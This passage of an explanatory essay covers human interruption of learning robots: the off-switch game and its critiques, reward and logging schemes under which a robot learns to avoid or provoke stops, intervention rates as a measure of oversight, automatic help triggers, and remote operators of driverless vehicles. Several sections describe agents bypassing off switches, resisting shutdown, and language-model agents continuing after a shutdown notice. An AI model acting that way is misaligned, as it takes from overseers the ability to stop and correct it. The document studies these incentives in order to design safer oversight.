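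In simple cases, choosing which action to log can solve this. If the log records the action the learner chose instead of the random one that was executed, Q-learning treats the randomness as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. A robot's software could therefore log the executed action when an operator overrides the policy, and the intended action when a worn motor slips. It has to store both actions and the reason they differ.

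### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility makes a learner disregard interruptions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the off switch as a source of information. In the game, a robot considers an action worth U to a person. It can bypass the switch and act at once, turn itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. The key assumption is that the robot aims to maximise what the person wants but is uncertain what that is.

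Suppose the robot believes U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person always decides correctly, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person blocks the action whenever it is bad. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse with a perfectly rational person, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

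If people make mistakes, waiting beats acting in this example only if the person's error rate is lower than the robot's probability of being wrong. A robot that is 60% sure defers to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, while one that is 95% sure defers only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar trade-off in a model where people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

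Real operators may not be reliable enough for a robot to accept their stops. In the *Q-OIL* study, even the best operator's corrections improved on the robot's own action only about 70% of the time. If stops were equally unreliable, a robot that was more than about 70% confident in its action would bypass them. Stops are probably more reliable, though, because they take no skill at the controls.

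Designers can't solve this by making the robot permanently unsure, because that makes it less useful. In the team's simulations, the loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Objections and replies

The robot's uncertainty helps only if its model of what people might want is sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a robot a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses a sign in its reward function. In half of those cases, the robot takes an action worth −50 to the person and ignores an instruction to shut down, because no instruction can correct a mistake that the robot's model doesn't allow for. The average loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 per game, more than the person can gain. If the robot is hard-coded to obey, the person can gain 0.9 on average, but the loss returns if the robot can choose a path that bypasses the shutdown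 button.

Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown has problems too. If the reward is large, the robot shuts itself down even when it is working properly. If the reward only makes up for what the robot loses by being shut down, a slight advantage from going around the button is enough to make the robot avoid it. Carey concludes that the theorems are no substitute for a working shutdown button. An emergency stop on a separate circuit provides one, but a mobile robot can still learn to leave the range of the remote control.

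A robot may also know things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which version the code works with.

| Value of running the code | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
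| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always asks first, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the code is worth −1 on average to them, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. The average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore bypasses a perfectly rational user in half of the cases. Giving the user more information doesn't always solve this, because Garber and colleagues prove that it can make the best policy defer less.

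In the original game, the person is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Milli and colleagues found that a robot with a good model of an imperfect person can serve that person better by sometimes disobeying.

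Some replies keep the robot's uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch when the person isn't fully rational, so uncertainty is necessary in that model, though it may not be sufficient. Other replies replace uncertainty, as *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does by giving the agent a small set of separate goals. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes these goals as lexicographic, meaning that a higher-ranked goal always takes precedence.

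A related debate concerns agents in general. *The Shutdown Problem* proves that agents satisfying some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, and that more patient agents will give up more to do so. In reinforcement learning, patience corresponds to a discount factor close to 1. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that such arguments need substantial further assumptions to support predictions of catastrophe. One of the theorem's conditions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, and some natural responses reject this condition. Some language-model agents have continued working after a shutdown notice, but Thorstad notes that clearer instructions reduced or eliminated this behavior.

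### What current training schemes encourage

Current robot policies don't infer an operator's wishes from a stop, so the off-switch game describes a possible design. The doorway example applies more directly. Methods that only imitate, such as HG-DAgger, don't maximise future reward, so they have no such incentive to influence interventions. In reinforcement learning, whether the incentive is to avoid or seek interruptions depends on the reward and the log.

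| What the software does at an intervention | What this encourages | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Logs the operator's action as the executed one, and values the next state by the robot's own policy | Neither avoiding nor seeking interventions | Proofs for stored tables of values, and small simulations |
| Logs a stop as the end of the episode | Avoiding stops if the remaining reward is positive, seeking them if it is negative | Calculation, and simulations of avoidance |
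| Penalises the step before the intervention | Avoiding interventions | Proofs and simulations; real arms have learned tasks this way |
| Adds a bonus to corrective steps, with a single critic | Provoking corrections | Calculation, and a small grid simulation |
| Credits a rescued attempt's success to the mistakes before the rescue | Relying on rescue | Reported as a problem in training real arms |

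Many actor-critic methods, including Q-OIL's task critic, belong in the first row. But the proofs don't cover the neural networks they use or the limited practice a physical robot gets.

A penalty can remove this neutrality. If the software subtracts a penalty p from the reward for the step before each turn at the doorway, the short route's Q-learning value becomes 10 − p/2, and any penalty above 6 makes the robot take the long route. That is useful if the operator objects to the short route, but not if the operator was only holding the door for someone. The robot can also learn to avoid interventions instead of doing its task, as with the RLIF lander that never landed. A bonus teaches the robot to seek interventions, so Q-OIL keeps it out of its task critic.

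A stop that ends the episode can lead a robot to avoid or seek stops, even without an explicit penalty or bonus for being stopped. Suppose a robot arm gets a reward of −1 per step, needs 30 more steps to finish, and gets 10 for success. Continuing yields −20 in total and being stopped yields 0, so the arm does better by provoking a stop. If the reward for success is 100, continuing yields 70, and the arm learns from the same log to avoid stops.

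Training on physical robots has to deal with some of these effects. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes how the success signal spreads through a whole attempt and gives poor actions undeserved credit. In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) counter this by lowering the values of up to ten robot steps before each intervention, relative to a reference action learned from successful human data. When the operator marks a state as unrecoverable, their software assigns it the penalty for continuing without success instead of 0, so the robot can't escape that penalty by reaching the state. The software also doesn't treat running out of time as the end of the task.

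With these measures, a UR5e arm reached 90% success on each of five tasks after 18 to 63 minutes of training, and finished at 91.7% to 100%. This shows that the method as a whole works on a physical robot. However, the team recorded only success, intervention rate and episode length, none of which shows whether the arm had learned to influence its operator. A direct test would train the same robot twice on two routes like those in the doorway example, with the same operator and reward, changing only how the software logs a stop.

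## How much human oversight remains as interventions become rarer

Developers of learning robots usually report a falling intervention rate as a sign that the robot needs less supervision. Liu and colleagues used the rate to measure the operator's workload in Sirius, but they call it a simplistic measure. Their operator still had to watch the robot constantly, so halving the interventions would not halve the time spent supervising. The rate is also an unreliable measure of the robot's progress, because it can fall when the robot hasn't improved.

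### Three ways to reach the same rate

Suppose the arm that carries bowls makes 100 attempts in its first week. In 40 of them it is about to spill or break something, and the operator stops it in 36, so the intervention rate is 36%. A month later the rate is 18%. The table gives three possible explanations.

| Attempts out of 100 | First week | Robot has improved | Operator misses more | Robot has learned to avoid stops |
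|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm is about to spill or break something | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Operator stops it | 36 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Operator misses it | 4 | 2 | 22 | 2 |
| Arm hovers until time runs out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Arm delivers the bowl without help | 60 | 80 | 60 | 50 |

If the operator has stopped paying attention, the arm is no better than in the first week and causes 22 accidents instead of 4. If the arm has learned to avoid being stopped, like the simulated lander that never landed, it causes fewer accidents but also delivers fewer bowls.

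Testing the policy with nobody intervening would show whether it has improved, because the robot would deliver more bowls than before only if it had. A second person can check the operator by reviewing a random sample of recordings, including attempts in which nobody intervened. That review would show that the operator caught 90% of the dangerous moments in the first week and 45% a month later. Counting attempts that run out of time would reveal the hovering. To find out whether the stops caused the hovering, the team could train a second copy of the policy without using the stops and see whether it hovers too.

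Another weakness of a rate per time step is that it falls when the robot slows down. Ten seconds of steering is 17% of a one-minute attempt but 8% of a two-minute one.

Sirius passes the first two checks. Liu and colleagues tested each new policy without human help, and the policies succeeded more often as the intervention rate fell. The robot and its operator together completed every task, so the operator can't have missed many errors that mattered. Many reports of falling intervention rates lack one or both of these results.

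### A trigger that predicts objections

The rate of human intervention can also fall because software takes over part of the operator's job, as in robot-gated training, where the software decides when to ask for help. Older robot-gated methods train several networks, compare their outputs to estimate how uncertain the policy is, and ask for help when uncertainty is high. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives examples of this approach failing in a driving simulator. The uncertainty measure gave no warning when the car ahead turned suddenly, and it triggered a request for help on a curve that the learner could already handle.

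Their method, AIM, learns to predict when a person would object. It trains a critic on states in which the expert has driven, with these targets:

Q(s, expert's action) = −1

Q(s, learner's action) = +1, if the two actions differ by more than a set amount

An ordinary critic update with the reward set to zero spreads these values to earlier states, so the learner can ask for help before it makes a mistake. As the learner acts more like the expert, fewer of its actions get the target of +1, and it asks for help less often.

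AIM requests help when the learner's action scores above the 95th percentile of scores on the learner's own past states. The learner regains control once its action would be nearly the same as the expert's. Because the threshold is a percentile, it picks out the most doubtful 5% of moments for a poor driver and an excellent one alike, whether or not those moments are dangerous.

Cai and colleagues gave every method a budget of about 2,000 steps of expert time. Driving always counts toward this budget, but watching counts only when the expert, rather than the software, decides when to intervene.

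| Method | Steps the expert drove | Steps of practice in total | Success afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (expert decides) | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| Thrifty-DAgger (mainly uncertainty) | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

The expert succeeded 84% of the time. With HG-DAgger, someone would have had to watch all 7,700 steps of practice to supervise them. AIM reduces the time a person spends watching but not the time they spend driving, since its expert drove more than twice as many steps as HG-DAgger's.

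This accounting assumes that an expert who isn't watching can take over instantly and drive well. The experts in this study were neural networks, which can do that, but people need time to take in the situation first. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no tests with people and assumed an expert who always acts correctly.

At moments that called for a sharp turn or sudden braking, the share of the learner's actions that differed from the expert's fell faster with AIM than with the two uncertainty-based methods. This shows that the learner got better at handling danger, but it doesn't measure how often the trigger didn't fire at dangerous moments.

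### A trigger that compares the robot with past successes

Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, tested automatic handovers on a real robot with two arms. Their software keeps a memory of successful recordings. Five times a second, it takes the current camera images and the first 40 actions of the chunk the policy is about to carry out, looks up similar moments in the memory and computes two scores:

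- Visual support is the similarity between the current images and the remembered ones. The camera with the worst match sets the score, so one good view can't hide a mismatch in another.
- Action risk is the distance between the planned movements and the movements recorded at those similar moments. The arm with the worst match sets this score.

Visual support drops if someone has moved the shelf. Action risk rises if the scene looks normal but the policy is about to open the gripper where every recording keeps it closed.

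The thresholds come from six expert demonstrations that the policy never trained on. The software rejects a plan if its visual support falls in the lowest 5% of scores from those demonstrations, or its action risk in the highest 5%. Two rejections in a row pass control to the operator. The policy keeps planning while the operator drives, and it gets control back after two acceptable plans in a row. The thresholds for returning control are stricter, at 30% instead of 5%, which keeps control from switching back and forth.

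The team started with 30 demonstrations for each of seven tasks, such as folding a towel or packing a box. It then ran two rounds of corrections and tested each policy 25 times per task without human help.

| Training data | Average success | Average additional recorded time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 30.9% | – |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 465.5 s |
| Corrections, operator chooses when to switch | 68.6% | 179.9 s |
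| Corrections, software chooses when to switch | 80.0% | 122.9 s |

Automatic switching took 74% less additional time than the extra demonstrations and 32% less than manual switching. Manual switching did better on two tasks, but by only one success in 25 on each. Tang and Zhi attribute the overall difference to operators handing control back late, so that the recordings include stretches the policy could already manage, which dilute the useful part.

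The times cover only the seconds when someone was driving the robot. A person still had to stay at the controls for the rest of each attempt, because the software could alert them to take over at any moment.

The team measured the trigger's errors on one part of one task, opening the lid of a box. In ten runs they shifted the box by 5 cm so that the grasp failed, and in ten they left it alone. The trigger called the operator in all ten disturbed runs and in none of the normal ones. An older monitor, LazyDAgger, caught four of the ten failures and gave false alarms in eight of the ten normal runs. But ten runs are too few to establish reliability, because a trigger that misses one failure in five would still catch all ten about 11% of the time.

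Both scores were necessary. Without the visual support score, the software missed every shifted box because the policy's movements still looked normal. It often handed control back too early without the action risk score.

In another test, the team lowered the object so that the camera image hardly changed but the gripper closed above it. The trigger still caught all ten failures, because the software tracks how far the attempt has progressed through the matching recordings and calls the operator when those recordings end. With that tracking switched off, the trigger caught three.

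### Software that also makes the correction

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, replace the human correction as well as the human decision. They added their software to HIL-SERL, in which a robot learns from a success reward while a person steps in. A value function V, trained beforehand on successful and failed recordings, estimates progress from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. The software intervenes when progress stalls:

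risk = (1 − V) · Σ 0.9ⁱ · (0.005 − change in V i steps ago)

The sum covers the last eight steps. A network predicts the risk, and the software intervenes when the prediction is zero or more. If V has stayed at 0.4 for eight steps, the sum is 0.005 × 5.7 = 0.028, the risk is 0.6 × 0.028 = 0.017, and the software intervenes. If V had risen by 0.01 at each step, the risk would be −0.017 and the policy would continue.

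The software then searches its memory of earlier episodes for a similar moment and sets the goal to a much better state that the robot reached later in the same episode. A separate recovery policy produces eight actions towards that goal. The person can still take over if something looks unsafe.

On five real tasks, including plugging in a memory module and folding a towel, the share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. Success after training rose from 81% to 88%, or seven more successes in 100 test runs. But the share of human steps excludes steps under the recovery policy, so it would fall even if the robot needed rescuing as often as before.

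The evidence about the trigger's errors is weak. The trigger scored 0.882 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. However, the team decided which moments called for an intervention by applying fixed rules to the value function's own output, looking for declines, plateaus and sudden drops. A high score therefore shows that the trigger reproduces these patterns, but is little evidence of whether a person would have stepped in. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a poor value function could trigger recovery too early or too late, and that the memory may not cover new kinds of failure.

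### What is lost when the person doesn't choose the moment

All three triggers detect a departure from what worked before, but an operator may stop a robot for other reasons. In the bowl session, the full shelf might have set off a trigger if the recordings showed only empty ones, but no trigger could have fired just because the operator had decided that the bowl was needed on the table.

The learner also loses information when nobody is watching. Methods such as EIL and MILE treat the absence of intervention as approval, which makes sense only if someone is watching the robot. A robot's request for help shows where its software detected a problem, which isn't necessarily where a person would have intervened.

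Another difficulty is that the trigger and the policy learn from much of the same data. Tang and Zhi rebuild their system's memory after every round, adding the operator's latest corrections. If the operator has a bad habit, such as dragging the bowl across the table, the policy learns it and the monitor starts to classify it as normal.

A team using AutoIntervene could keep some oversight by adding a pause button that works at any time and reviewing random stretches in which the trigger did not fire. Both measures take human time, which automating the decision to intervene was meant to save. In Sirius, Liu and colleagues left that decision to the operator because they wanted to guarantee that the robot completed its tasks.

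### Remote helpers for driverless vehicles

Companies already run robot-gated supervision on a large scale in driverless cars and trucks. The human supervisors usually can't drive the vehicle remotely. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a remote specialist at the trucking company Aurora answers a truck's request with information or advice, and the truck acts on it only if it can find a safe way to do so.

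Waymo's driverless taxi service works in a similar way. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent, although not every car is on the road at once. Agents answer a question from one car, usually within seconds, and then wait for the next. They don't try to watch all the cars, since one person could not watch 43.

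In its letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo says that agents can also suggest a path around an obstacle, though the car may reject the suggestion. Specially trained staff can move a stopped car at 2 miles per hour to get it off a fast road, but by February 2026 they had used this tool only in training.

Tesla gives its operators more control. They too connect only when a car or a passenger requests help, according to Tesla's letter to Markey. They can then nudge the car forwards or backwards, change its route or restart its systems. As a last resort, they can drive it themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla didn't disclose how many operators it has.

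Nobody outside these companies can calculate an intervention rate. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, all seven companies Markey questioned refused to say how often their operators help. Waymo reports that requests per mile have fallen and that its cars resolve most requests before an agent answers, but it gives no figures. Even a measured fall would be ambiguous, because a car that sends fewer requests may be more capable or may fail to detect when it needs help.

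A remote agent can give a wrong answer even when the car requests help at the right moment. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, and the US National Transportation Safety Board, which gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is still investigating.

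Markey's office cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' claim that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. The car had behaved correctly until a person advised it. That person had to answer a single yes-or-no question about a scene they hadn't been watching. Someone who had watched the car approach the bus might have answered differently, but no company with 43 cars per agent could have someone watching every car.

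The companies keep records of these sessions. Waymo logs and audits every interaction, Tesla audits a selection each week, and Aurora reviews recordings for "product enhancements". None of the three says whether it uses the operators' answers to train its driving software.

The company 1X is more open about this for its home robot, NEO. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes a plan for the first customers in which employees wearing virtual-reality headsets see through the robot's cameras and do the more complex tasks by remote control. The company uses these sessions to train the robot. Owners can opt out of helping to improve it, according to a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. The employees don't live with the robot, and their preferences about details such as where bowls belong may differ from the owner's.

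### What European law requires

Two EU laws deal with a person's ability to interrupt such machines. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand the system's limits, monitor it and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
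- disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The EU AI Act requires human oversight to suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting, so it doesn't demand that someone watch every robot all the time. The requirement applies only to high-risk systems, which in machinery are mainly those where machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the arm. A policy that only carries bowls, on an arm with a conventional safety system, would usually not be high-risk.

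Article 14 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. They also agreed that the rules on AI in machinery would come through the Machinery Regulation instead of directly from the Act.

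The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works at all times and in every operating mode, as a backup to other protection. A machine whose behaviour continues to evolve through learning must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. Autonomous mobile machines may also need a supervisory function that lets a remote supervisor stop the machine or bring it to a safe position, and that alerts the supervisor to dangerous situations.

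The stop is the easiest of these duties to meet, provided it runs on a separate circuit and isn't an instruction the policy may ignore. Effective monitoring is much harder to demonstrate. Neither law sets a maximum number of robots per person, a reaction time or a share of failures the supervisor must catch. A working stop button doesn't help if the supervisor notices the problem too late, as people often do after a long period without faults. Meeting the duty to alert the supervisor requires a trigger, and the published tests of such triggers on real robots are small or use labels that the software itself produced.

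A manufacturer could get better evidence by planting harmless faults at unpredictable moments during normal shifts and counting how many the operator stops in time. Twenty planted faults would be enough to distinguish an operator who catches 90% of dangerous moments from one who catches 45%, since the first would stop about 18 and the second about 9.
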